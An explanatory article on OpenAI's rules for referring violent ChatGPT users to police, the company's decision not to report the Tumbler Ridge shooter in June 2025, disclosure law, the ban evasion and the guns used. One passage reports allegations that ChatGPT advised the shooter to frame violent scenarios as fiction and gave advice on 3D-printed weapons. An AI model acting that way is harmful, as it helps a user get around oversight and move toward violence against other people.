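# OpenAI's rules for reporting violent users to police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

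## How ChatGPT is monitored and when OpenAI may call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and half-brother at home, killed six more people at her former school and then killed herself. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989. Sixteen days later OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that the company had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, and that it would report the same account to the police under the new criteria (O'Leary, 2026).

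The report that OpenAI did not make in 2025 would have been a referral, which is a report about a user that the company sends to the police on its own initiative. The referral threshold is how dangerous a user must appear before the company makes one. Most of the argument since the shooting has been about where that threshold should be and whether a private company should set it.

### What can happen to a conversation

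OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT use for signs of rule-breaking, and trained staff read some of what it flags. This automated detection relies partly on classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises known files by a kind of digital fingerprint. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so staff can read only a small fraction of what people type, and nearly all users are monitored only by software.

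Human reviewers then look at the flagged message, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the person meant by it. A novelist, a student frightened by the news and someone preparing an attack might all ask about a past school shooting in similar words.

A reviewer who finds nothing seriously wrong dismisses the case without penalizing the user. If the user has broken OpenAI's usage policies badly enough, OpenAI bans the account. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Cases that look dangerous get a more detailed investigation, which can end in a referral to the police.

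OpenAI can ban a user for breaking a rule, but it refers a user to the police only if staff conclude that the user may be about to hurt somebody. According to O'Leary, reviewers considered both questions in June 2025, and the company decided that the account violated the usage policies but did not warrant a referral, so it banned the account without telling the police. The police learn of a ban only if OpenAI chooses to tell them, and it does not report most bans, including those for violence. Once OpenAI has closed an account, it can no longer see what that person is asking unless they return under another account and the company recognises them.

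OpenAI has worded the threshold in slightly different ways. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy. O'Leary's letter gave the threshold, which the account had not met, as "credible and imminent planning". By April 2026 the published phrase was "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the company no longer expected a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack.

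Planning and risk are different, although single nouns in a letter and two web posts should not be given too much weight. A reviewer can usually find a plan only if it appears in the conversation, but can infer a risk from a pattern of remarks, none of which amounts to a plan. All three versions use "imminent", which concerns how soon the harm might come. The letter and the April post also use "credible", which concerns how likely the harm is, but the August wording does not.

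OpenAI has argued against reporting everyone who worries a reviewer because too many reports can also do harm. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the company said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns.

### Referrals and government data requests

Police can also get information about users through government data requests, in which the police or another agency asks OpenAI for a user's data. News coverage can easily confuse these requests with referrals, which OpenAI initiates.

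OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, sets out the legal process that agencies need to get user data. American authorities need a subpoena (a legal demand for records), court order or warrant to get what the company calls non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. They need a warrant or its equivalent to get content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT produced in return. OpenAI may accept legal process from police outside the United States if it would bind a company in their own country and if handing over the data is consistent with American law and international human rights norms. Otherwise, those police must go through treaties under which governments help each other gather evidence, or through similar channels between governments. OpenAI tells the user before handing over data, except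 where the law forbids this or in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which a warning could endanger someone.

The policy also lets OpenAI hand over data without a court order if it believes this is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. An officer who requests such an emergency disclosure must describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case. This version of the policy took effect six months after the ban, so it doesn't show exactly which rules the company followed in June 2025, but OpenAI was handling emergency requests later that year.

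The counts below for late 2025 come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and those for early 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
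| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Emergency requests nearly tripled from one half-year to the next but remain rare, and only one in ten produced any data in late 2025. The report does not explain why the rest produced none. OpenAI may have judged that there was no emergency, the requests may have lacked the required details, or there may have been no matching account.

None of these figures include referrals. Data requests cannot replace referrals, because an officer can only ask about someone the police already have a reason to ask about, and must also suspect that the person uses ChatGPT. When the only warning sign is in the conversations themselves, no one but the company can alert the police.

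### What the law allowed in June 2025

Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from an Irish company. Most others, including Canadians, get it from OpenAI OpCo, an American company, so American law governs what the company may reveal about a user in British Columbia. Canadian privacy law also has rules on such disclosures.

The American rules are in a 1986 chapter of the United States Code, *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, better known as the Stored Communications Act. Generally, a company that offers electronic communication or remote computing services to the public must not knowingly divulge the contents of communications it stores for its customers, and must not give customer records to a governmental entity. Under one exception, § 2702(b)(8), a provider may divulge contents to a governmental entity if it believes in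 good faith that an emergency has put "any person" in danger of death or serious injury and that it must disclose the contents immediately. The full text of the section, which FindLaw reproduces, has a parallel exception for customer records such as names and addresses.

The exception depends on what the provider believes in good faith, so it still covers a company that honestly raises a false alarm. The danger may be to "any person", so nobody has to know who the victim would be. But the emergency must be pressing enough to require disclosure without delay, and the provider may pass on only the communications that relate to it, rather than the user's whole history.

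Whether the exception applied to Van Rootselaar's account depends on how one reads the conversations. If OpenAI saw no credible and imminent planning, it would have had trouble claiming a good-faith belief that an emergency required immediate disclosure. But someone who read the same messages as the prelude to an attack could have honestly held that belief. The statute therefore allowed a referral if the people making the decision thought the danger was real and urgent.

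The emergency exception may not cover disclosure to Canadian police. It applies to a "governmental entity", a term the chapter defines in a different section (§ 2711), and nothing in the exception itself shows that a Canadian police force would qualify. The list has a separate exception for foreign governments, but it applies to orders they issue under an agreement with the United States, not to tips. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by calling an American agency such as the FBI and letting it alert the Canadians. Sharing only a name and address is less of a problem, because the Act lets a provider give customer records to a governmental entity in an emergency and to "any person other than a governmental entity" even without one. OpenAI does not seem to regard the border as an obstacle, since O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police for referrals.

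It is also unclear whether the 1986 Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry or store customers' messages, whereas ChatGPT users exchange messages with the provider's own software. OpenAI acts as though the Act applies, since its data request policy cites a neighbouring section, § 2703(f), on preserving records. If the Act did not apply, neither would its ban on disclosure or the exceptions to that ban, and OpenAI would have had more freedom to call the police.

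The *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, is the relevant law in Canada, where it is the federal privacy law for the private sector. Parliament last amended it in March 2025, so the current wording was already in place when OpenAI banned the account. Section 7(3) lists the cases in which an organisation may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Some of these cases correspond to data requests. An organisation may comply with a warrant, or answer a government institution that has asked for the information and identified its lawful authority to obtain it. Two other cases in the list fit a referral.

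Under paragraph (d), an organisation may disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed". The breach does not have to put anyone's life in danger. The requirement for reasonable grounds is stricter than the American exception, which requires only an honest belief.

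Paragraph (e) is closer to the American rule. It allows disclosure to a person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, which is broader than death or serious physical injury. But a company that reported a user under this paragraph would have to tell that user in writing and without delay, which is a problem if the user is planning an attack. Paragraph (d) has no such requirement.

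These provisions all permit disclosure without requiring it, so a company that saw a threat and kept quiet would not have broken the disclosure rules of either statute. Both countries' exceptions use the word "may", and the American ones appear in § 2702, "Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records", which is followed by a separate section on required disclosure. PIPEDA does allow disclosure that is "required by law", but the requirement has to come from some other law. Writing for a Canadian technology-law clinic in May 2026, Giansante found no clear legal framework that imposed such a requirement for dangerous chatbot conversations (*The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*).

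The same distinction appears in OpenAI's own documents. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to the police. In April 2026 it wrote that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, "we notify law enforcement". The later wording is firmer, but it is still a company rule that OpenAI can change.

### The people and institutions involved

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks into misuse of the company's products. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) covered the April 2026 apology to Tumbler Ridge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

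The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is Canada's national police force and also the local police in Tumbler Ridge, so a warning would naturally have gone to it. The RCMP is now investigating the attack.

Evan Solomon, the federal minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, called OpenAI to a meeting with several ministers in late February 2026. O'Leary addressed her letter to him. He was still in the post on 3 December, when *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported his call for an international AI safety body.

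David Eby of the New Democratic Party led British Columbia's government at the time of the shooting. In September 2026 the government sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A month later Eby lost an election that he had called two years early. *B.C. election latest* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported a majority for the provincial Conservatives and Eby's resignation as party leader. He left office on 20 November, and Lorne Doerkson succeeded him as premier.

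## June 2025: the account is flagged and banned, and police are not told

The sequence of events in June 2025 is known mainly from two sources. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) drew on unnamed people familiar with the matter and on an OpenAI spokeswoman. Soon afterwards, O'Leary gave the company's version in her letter to the Canadian government.

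Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days that June, according to the newspaper's unnamed sources. OpenAI's software flagged the posts, which alarmed employees who read them. About a dozen staff debated what to do. Some thought the writing pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the RCMP until after the attack, eight months later.

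Neither The Wall Street Journal nor O'Leary named the leaders who ended the debate or said how long it lasted. They also did not say what day the account was flagged, or whether OpenAI banned it before or after deciding against a referral.

OpenAI has confirmed that the account was flagged, reviewed by people and banned, and that it did not refer the case to police. It also told 1130 NewsRadio, a Vancouver station, that it had considered a referral. The evidence for the staff debate is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources. Mother Jones, an American magazine, wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had later confirmed the sequence of events, but O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a split among the staff.

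Some retellings have also changed who appears to have made the decision. Fortune (2026), covering Altman's apology in April, wrote that a dozen staffers debated whether to alert the authorities "but ultimately decided not to", which sounds as if the staff decided together. According to the original report, leaders made the decision, and some of the staff had wanted to alert the authorities.

It is also somewhat unclear what the software detected. 1130 NewsRadio reported that OpenAI had flagged the account as misused in "furtherance of violent activities". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) described systems that scan for misuse in general, including the possible furthering of violence. The phrase may therefore be the name of a category that the software looks for, rather than a finding that this user was preparing an attack.

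Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, quoted a lawsuit that lawyers filed in April for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If it did, the label seems to conflict with O'Leary's statement that the company found no credible and imminent planning, but both could be true. A label that covers activity and planning together can apply to a user who did only one of them, and reviewers read flagged conversations partly to find out which.

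### What "credible" and "imminent" require

The OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that a referral to police would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Under that standard, the risk had to be both credible and imminent.

To find a threat credible, a reviewer has to believe that the user means it and could carry it out. Signs of this might include access to a gun, a grievance against real people, practical questions that go beyond what a novelist would need, or a fixation that lasts for days. A date, or a preparation that makes sense only just before an attack, would suggest that the threat is imminent.

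A case can meet one condition and not the other. A teenager who types after a bad exam that he'll blow up the school tomorrow has made an imminent threat, but few reviewers would find it credible. Someone who has a rifle at home and writes about shooting people every evening for a week may pose a credible threat without giving any hint of when they would act.

So a case in which a user describes violence without a date or a target doesn't meet the imminence requirement, unless something else in the conversation shows that an attack is close. The missing target mostly makes the danger less credible, because the user doesn't seem to have chosen any victims, but someone can be serious about attacking a crowd or a school without naming anybody. Reviewers could be quite sure that such a user was dangerous and still conclude that the case fell below the threshold.

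That may be what happened here. If the account would meet the criteria only because users no longer have to state the target, means and timing of an attack, the June conversations probably lacked at least one of the three. O'Leary did not say which was missing, or whether the account had failed on credibility, imminence or both.

If the case failed only on imminence, a dozen colleagues could have read the same messages and disagreed about a referral without anyone misreading them. The staff who wanted to call the police saw a sign of potential real-world violence, which is a judgement about credibility. The plaintiffs similarly allege, in complaints quoted by Bond, that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". That wording covers credibility and gives some indication of the target, but not of timing. Even if the allegation is true, leaders could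 have accepted the finding and still refused a referral because nothing showed when the violence would happen.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", with "or" instead of "and". Under that wording, a user with a credible plan for next year would qualify, and OpenAI would be making the much stronger claim that this account's conversations showed neither a credible plan nor an imminent one. But the version with "and" is more likely to be the actual rule, because it appears in O'Leary's signed letter and in the company's statements to The Wall Street Journal and 1130 NewsRadio.

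OpenAI gave all of these wordings after the attack. But a user who gave no hint of when they might act would not have met the August 2025 wording either, which is the closest in time to the decision.

Imminence is the harder condition to defend. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If she had no date in mind in June, OpenAI applied its rule correctly to someone who went on to kill eight people, and the rule was at fault. The gap doesn't prove that she had no date in mind, because people postpone or abandon attacks. Waiting for a danger to become imminent makes most sense when somebody keeps watching and can reassess the case. When OpenAI concluded that the danger was not yet close enough to report, it also banned the account, so it could no longer monitor her conversations there.

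There is a legal reason for some condition of this kind, since a company that reported distant dangers might have trouble relying on the American emergency exception, but O'Leary did not give this as a reason for the decision.

OpenAI's concerns about privacy and needless distress, which it repeated to The Wall Street Journal, are reasons to set a high threshold for telling police. It is unclear whether anyone also weighed them when deciding whether to report this account. If so, the same concerns counted against a report twice, once in the wording of the rule and again in its application.

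### Who made the decision

Early reports referred only to OpenAI's "leaders", but lawsuits have since named individuals. On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school during the shooting, including students and teachers, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or his staff had overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denied that Lehane was involved.

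In March, the parents of an injured girl claimed in a Canadian court that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's planning (Fortune, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026, summarising the Guardian's coverage).

| Statement | Who made it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI considered a referral and decided against it | OpenAI, to 1130 NewsRadio | Confirmed |
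| Some staff urged leaders to alert the police, and the leaders declined | Unnamed sources, to The Wall Street Journal | Reported |
| OpenAI knew that she was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack | An injured girl's parents, in Fortune | Alleged; OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning |
| The safety team found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP | Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, in Bond | Alleged |
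| Lehane, or someone under him, overruled the team, and Altman approved | Plaintiffs in the September suits, in Bond | Alleged; Kwon denies that Lehane was involved |
| Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff | British Columbia, in Bot Mutiny | Alleged |
| Concern for public relations influenced the decision | The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, in Bond | Alleged; Kwon denies it |

The claims became more specific between February and September, but the public evidence for them did not become much stronger. In February, unnamed sources said that some employees had urged a report to police. The complaints instead attribute a finding and a recommendation to the Intelligence and Investigations team. Siding with one half of a divided group is fairly ordinary for managers, but overruling the company's own threat specialists would be much more serious.

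The allegation about Lehane has the least support. Lawyers for Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, wrote in her complaint that, "on information and belief", Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision. They also wrote that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use "on information and belief" for claims that a plaintiff believes but can't confirm first-hand, often because the proof is in the other side's files. Lehane is not a defendant. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer, said that Lehane was concerned about the political and public relations fallout, but Bond's report mentions no document or witness that supports this.

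British Columbia's lawyers cite OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal as the source for their version, so the province's claim and the newspaper's reporting are not independent evidence that leaders overruled staff. The February article also doesn't mention Altman, so it can't support the part of the claim about him.

In his statement to NPR, Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a role. But he did not say who made the decision or whether investigators had recommended a referral. He complained of false claims about "individuals who were not involved in the process", a group that might include Altman, but he named only Lehane.

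Kwon added that the investigations team and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. He is therefore well placed to know what happened, but he also has a stake in the answer. If his account is right, the decision most likely came from his own part of the company.

A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with the user, but the source was guessing at the motive from the outcome. Another source, who had direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, told the magazine that the company's safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. He was describing their general attitude, not this decision.

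Who decided, and why, matters a great deal for how much blame OpenAI deserves, and it also affects what would have helped. If the leaders honestly applied a rule that required signs of an imminent attack, other leaders would probably have decided the same way, and the remedy was to change the rule. If they were protecting the company's image, a looser rule might have made little difference.

### What reviewers could have known at the time

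OpenAI's reviewers had the conversations and whatever the account showed about its owner. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, The Wall Street Journal reported. A reviewer could have learned of this only if Van Rootselaar had mentioned it to ChatGPT.

The credibility condition requires OpenAI to judge whether a threat is credible before it calls the police, even though the police have more of the evidence. To judge whether someone who writes about shootings is dangerous, it helps a lot to know whether they can get a gun and whether they have a history of crises. The RCMP could have checked its own records for both.

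Mother Jones interviewed five specialists in threat assessment, who try to work out whether a worrying person will turn violent. It reported that a relative, teacher or colleague often sees only some of the warning signs, whereas a trained team can gather information from more places. One specialist, who works in American law enforcement, said that organisations write down a concern, discuss it and then "talk themselves out of it" because they fear making a wrongful report.

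Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often failed to respond properly to reports. These objections apply to what reviewers knew in June 2025 as much as to any later decision. A call to the RCMP would have connected the available information only if an officer had taken it seriously and looked into it.

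Some of the facts that now make the decision look worse became public only after the attack. They include a Roblox game in which Van Rootselaar simulated a mass shooting, photographs of her at a gun range, and her claim to have made a bullet cartridge with a 3-D printer. The Wall Street Journal gave no dates for these, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff had seen them in June 2025.

Later descriptions of her chats have the same weakness as evidence about June. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covered a Mother Jones article from September that, without describing its sources, described violent exchanges and advice from ChatGPT to present such scenarios as fiction. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covered another media report, about violent fantasies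 in the months before the shooting. By then Van Rootselaar may have been using her second account, which reviewers could not have read in June because she opened it after the ban. If the June conversations did look like fiction, though, reviewers had an innocent explanation for them, which would make the leaders' doubts easier to understand.

OpenAI also knew about the shooting when it reassessed the conversations and said it would refer the account to police today. Its reassessment therefore can't show how reviewers using the new criteria would have decided in June 2025, before the shooting.

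The staff's alarm is better evidence because it came eight months before anyone knew the outcome. A dozen employees would probably not have debated a routine violation, and some of them thought the risk was serious enough to justify calling the police. This rules out the defence that nobody could have seen the danger. But we know about this debate only because a massacre followed it. If the staff had similar debates about a hundred users that year and ninety-nine of those users hurt nobody, then their alarm was a poor predictor of violence. The Wall Street Journal did not report how often such debates took place.

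On the public evidence, it would have been reasonable to call the RCMP in June 2025, but the rule as OpenAI describes it also gave the company's leaders a plausible reason not to. A firmer judgement depends on the conversations. In April 2026, Mother Jones reported that none of the June logs were public. On 5 December, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered the shooter's communications with ChatGPT made public in the lawsuits. If the release includes the June messages, anyone will be able to check whether they mention a date, a named person or school, or a gun within her reach.

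## June 2025 to February 2026: the second account, the police contacts and the attack

After OpenAI banned her in June 2025, Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI discovered the account only after the RCMP named her as the shooter on 11 February 2026, and then shared it with police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary said Van Rootselaar had somehow evaded the systems meant to stop banned users from signing up again, and the company promised to strengthen those systems.

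The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, and it made her harder to assess because her second account had no history for reviewers to weigh. If the software flagged something in that account, reviewers would have seen what looked like a new user's first violation. The software may have flagged nothing if she wrote more cautiously than in June.

OpenAI found the second account within days of having a name to search for. The FBI told Canadian investigators about both accounts on 15 February, according to police documents described in CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). OpenAI's records must therefore have held something that linked the account to her, but searching for one known person is much easier than comparing every new user with everyone the company has ever banned.

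### What police and others could see

The police visits over Van Rootselaar's mental health went back several years. Dwayne McDonald, then commander of the RCMP in British Columbia, said officers had apprehended her more than once under the province's Mental Health Act and that some of these apprehensions led to a hospital visit, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In 2023 she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George, in northern British Columbia. The last known police visit before the attack, over concerns that included self-harm, was in spring 2025, shortly before OpenAI banned her account.

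Cheng and Jones, reporting for Reuters, described a deleted Reddit post in which she listed several psychiatric diagnoses and wrote that she had burnt her house down after taking hallucinogenic mushrooms. About five months before the attack, she joined a forum for videos of real deaths and violence, where she posted pictures of guns and looked at the profile of another school shooter.

| Warning sign | When | Who could have seen it |
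| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental-health calls and hospital stays | Several years, up to spring 2025 | RCMP, health services, family |
| Guns seized from the home and later returned | Seized about two years before the attack | RCMP, a court, the guns' owner |
| ChatGPT conversations about gun violence | June 2025 | OpenAI |
| Roblox game about shooting people in a mall | Before the attack, date unclear | Roblox and a handful of players |
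| Gun pictures on the violent-video forum | From about September 2025 | The forum's users and operators |
| Messages about planning the attack | November 2025 to February 2026 | A friend on Discord |

Some of these signs were easier to miss than others. Roblox told Cheng and Jones that the mall game had received only seven visits, and the company removed it the day after the attack. Pictures of guns also don't stand out on a forum full of violent videos.

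The RCMP knew more about her than anyone else on this list, but the police visits described in public were mostly about her own health and safety. The June conversations would have given officers a reason to worry about other people. The gun seizure may be an exception, if police feared she would hurt someone else. Court documents that might explain the seizure were under seal in February, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history of Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

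### The alleged conspiracy and the attack

One person allegedly knew far more than OpenAI or the police. On 6 October 2026, US authorities arrested James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, on a charge of conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country, according to Whatcom News' *Bellingham man charged with conspiracy to commit murder in BC school shooting* (2026), which was based on the US Attorney's press release. A judge refused bail a week later. A grand jury then indicted Bryant, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). The grand jury found probable cause for the case to proceed but did not decide whether he was guilty.

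The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) summarised the allegations in an FBI agent's sworn complaint. Bryant and Van Rootselaar met online about three years ago. They lost touch while Van Rootselaar was in an institution after setting her room on fire, then spoke every day for the six months before the murders. They used the messaging service Discord, where Van Rootselaar had two accounts. They allegedly prepared for the attack in messages sent from November 2025 to the day of the attack.

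Authorities quoted in ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) say Bryant, who identifies as female, tried at various points to talk Van Rootselaar out of the attack. But they allege that Bryant also gave Van Rootselaar money and advice, including on how to keep the plot secret, and agreed to broadcast the attack. The FBI says Bryant had the information and the ability to alert police but did not do so, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged over alleged role in Tumbler Ridge attack* (2026).

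The dates in the complaint are consistent with OpenAI's statement that it saw no imminent planning in June 2025, but only weakly support it. Van Rootselaar and Bryant resumed daily contact only around August, so their messages are poor evidence of what Van Rootselaar intended in June. The complaint suggests that she settled on her target late. On 6 January 2026, she allegedly asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. If she was still choosing between them in January, OpenAI's reviewers could hardly have learned the final target in June.

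On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed a 39-year-old educational assistant, five students aged 12 and 13, and then herself. Local officers reached the school within two minutes of the first call, according to the RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), released the next day. Air ambulances took two seriously injured people, aged 12 and 19, to hospital. The usual count of 27 injured seems to add these two to about 25 people whom police sent to the local clinic, where medical staff found no discernible physical injuries.

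McDonald said the next day that police believed she had acted alone. Within days, one of the online platforms she had used gave the RCMP information that led the force to contact the US Department of Homeland Security. The FBI opened its investigation soon afterwards. The RCMP (2026) described these events, without naming the platform, when US authorities announced the charge in October. It also said that charges in Canada were still possible.

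### Where the guns came from

Whether a referral could have prevented the attack depends heavily on the guns, and the official accounts of them conflict.

The day after the attack, the RCMP said officers had seized guns from the home "a couple of years ago" and returned them after their lawful owner petitioned a court. A relative told The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that police returned the guns about a month before the shooting. Van Rootselaar had held a minor's firearms licence, which let her borrow certain guns but not own any, but it expired in 2024. Her mother had a valid licence.

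On 13 February, McDonald said the returned guns were not the main weapons. Global News reported him as saying police had never seized either the shotgun believed to have been used at the home or the main firearm used at the school. He also said the origin of the school weapon was unknown.

The FBI complaint gives a different account. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) reported that Bryant told officers Van Rootselaar had stolen guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hidden them in her room. Its headline indicates that one of the guns in the complaint was a rifle the RCMP had once confiscated. On 24 November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported an allegation in a court filing that the RCMP had returned a gun Van Rootselaar later used in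 the attack.

Both accounts could be accurate. Police recovered two guns at the school, and McDonald's denial covered only the main weapon, so the returned rifle could be the other one. If the returned rifle was the main weapon, either McDonald or the filing is wrong. McDonald spoke three days after the attack, when his force was still tracing the guns, so he may have been mistaken. The FBI had months longer to investigate, but some of its account comes from a defendant who has an interest in how investigators see the case.

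The RCMP has released little that would settle the question. In a letter dated 23 September, Commissioner Mike Duheme said the force would keep details of the guns confidential while the investigation was active, according to The Canadian Press' *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (2026). In an October statement, the force said its silence did not mean it lacked answers, and that disclosure might have compromised prosecutions in either country. That is a normal reason for secrecy, but the RCMP also has an interest in the answer, because some of the blame would shift to the police and the court if the murder weapon was a gun that had been returned.

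It is also unclear how long the seized guns were out of the house, or whether the house was ever without guns. In August 2024 the shooter's mother posted a photograph on Facebook of guns in a cabinet. A retired RCMP weapons officer said all of them appeared to have been legal to own at the time, although the government later prohibited one, according to CFJC Today's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother were legal* (2026). Police may have seized guns after she took the picture, returned them before she took it, or seized only some of the guns in the house.

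### What a referral could have changed

Eby, then the premier, said in February that "it looks like OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent this tragedy". A referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack only if it had reached the RCMP, officers had connected it with the right person and had grounds to act, and their action had kept guns away from her for eight months.

A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would probably have reached the police, possibly through the FBI, which told investigators about the two accounts in February. OpenAI told Reuters that it had contacted law enforcement immediately after the shooter's name became public, but the RCMP documents date the FBI's message four days after that. The delay could have occurred at OpenAI, at the FBI or between the two police forces. Such a delay would have led to deaths if an attack had been hours away, but a few days would have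 made no difference in June 2025, months before the attack.

Police knew her under several surnames, including Jacobs, Strang and Van Rootselaar, which would have made it a little harder to match the report to her file. According to documents described by CFJC Today, the different names led officers to suspect on the day of the attack that there were two shooters. A clerk in another city who searched for the wrong surname might have found nothing. But Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 residents, and local officers had visited her home that spring. If the report had reached their detachment with a name or an address, somebody would very likely have recognised her.

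Officers would then have needed grounds to act. Describing violent scenarios to a chatbot is not obviously a crime, so an arrest looks unlikely unless the messages contained more than OpenAI has described. Seizing guns is easier. Global News explained that section 117.04 of Canada's Criminal Code lets police seize guns, sometimes without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone's possession of them endangers that person or others. Lawyers and firearms instructors told the outlet that police can also act if an unlicensed member of a household has access to the gun safe.

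Van Rootselaar had no valid licence in June 2025, and the FBI complaint suggests that she was later able to get into the safe. An officer visiting after a referral could have asked who had the key. Several days of conversations about shooting people, together with her psychiatric history and the recent visit over self-harm, would have made a fairly strong case for removing the guns. The police response would have depended heavily on what OpenAI sent, because a one-line warning about violent content would have been easier to ignore than the messages themselves with a note that trained staff had found them alarming.

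Keeping the guns out of the house until February 2026 is the most doubtful part. Under a 2023 law, anyone can ask a court for an emergency order that removes a person's guns, and a related order can make someone who lives with that person store guns elsewhere. Both last up to 30 days. An emergency order from June would have expired long before the attack unless a judge replaced it with a longer one, which can last up to five years. The guns' owner could have contested the longer order in court, and had already won once.

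The date police returned the guns therefore matters a great deal. If the relative's account is right, police still had the guns in June 2025. Officers would not have needed to seize them again, only to show the ChatGPT conversations to the court deciding whether to return them. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer who now teaches justice studies, told Global News that an owner might recover guns by showing that the person with mental-health problems was on proper medication and that there had been no incidents for a couple of years. A police report about fantasies of gun violence from only months earlier would have made that much harder to argue. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, said courts very rarely return guns anyway, especially in cases involving young people.

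If the guns were back home by June, the police would have had to seize them again and persuade a judge to reverse an earlier decision. If McDonald was right that the main weapon had never been in police hands, officers might have missed it a second time, or she might have got it after they left. The allegation that she took her guns from the family safe makes this less likely, because a safe is one of the first places an officer would look.

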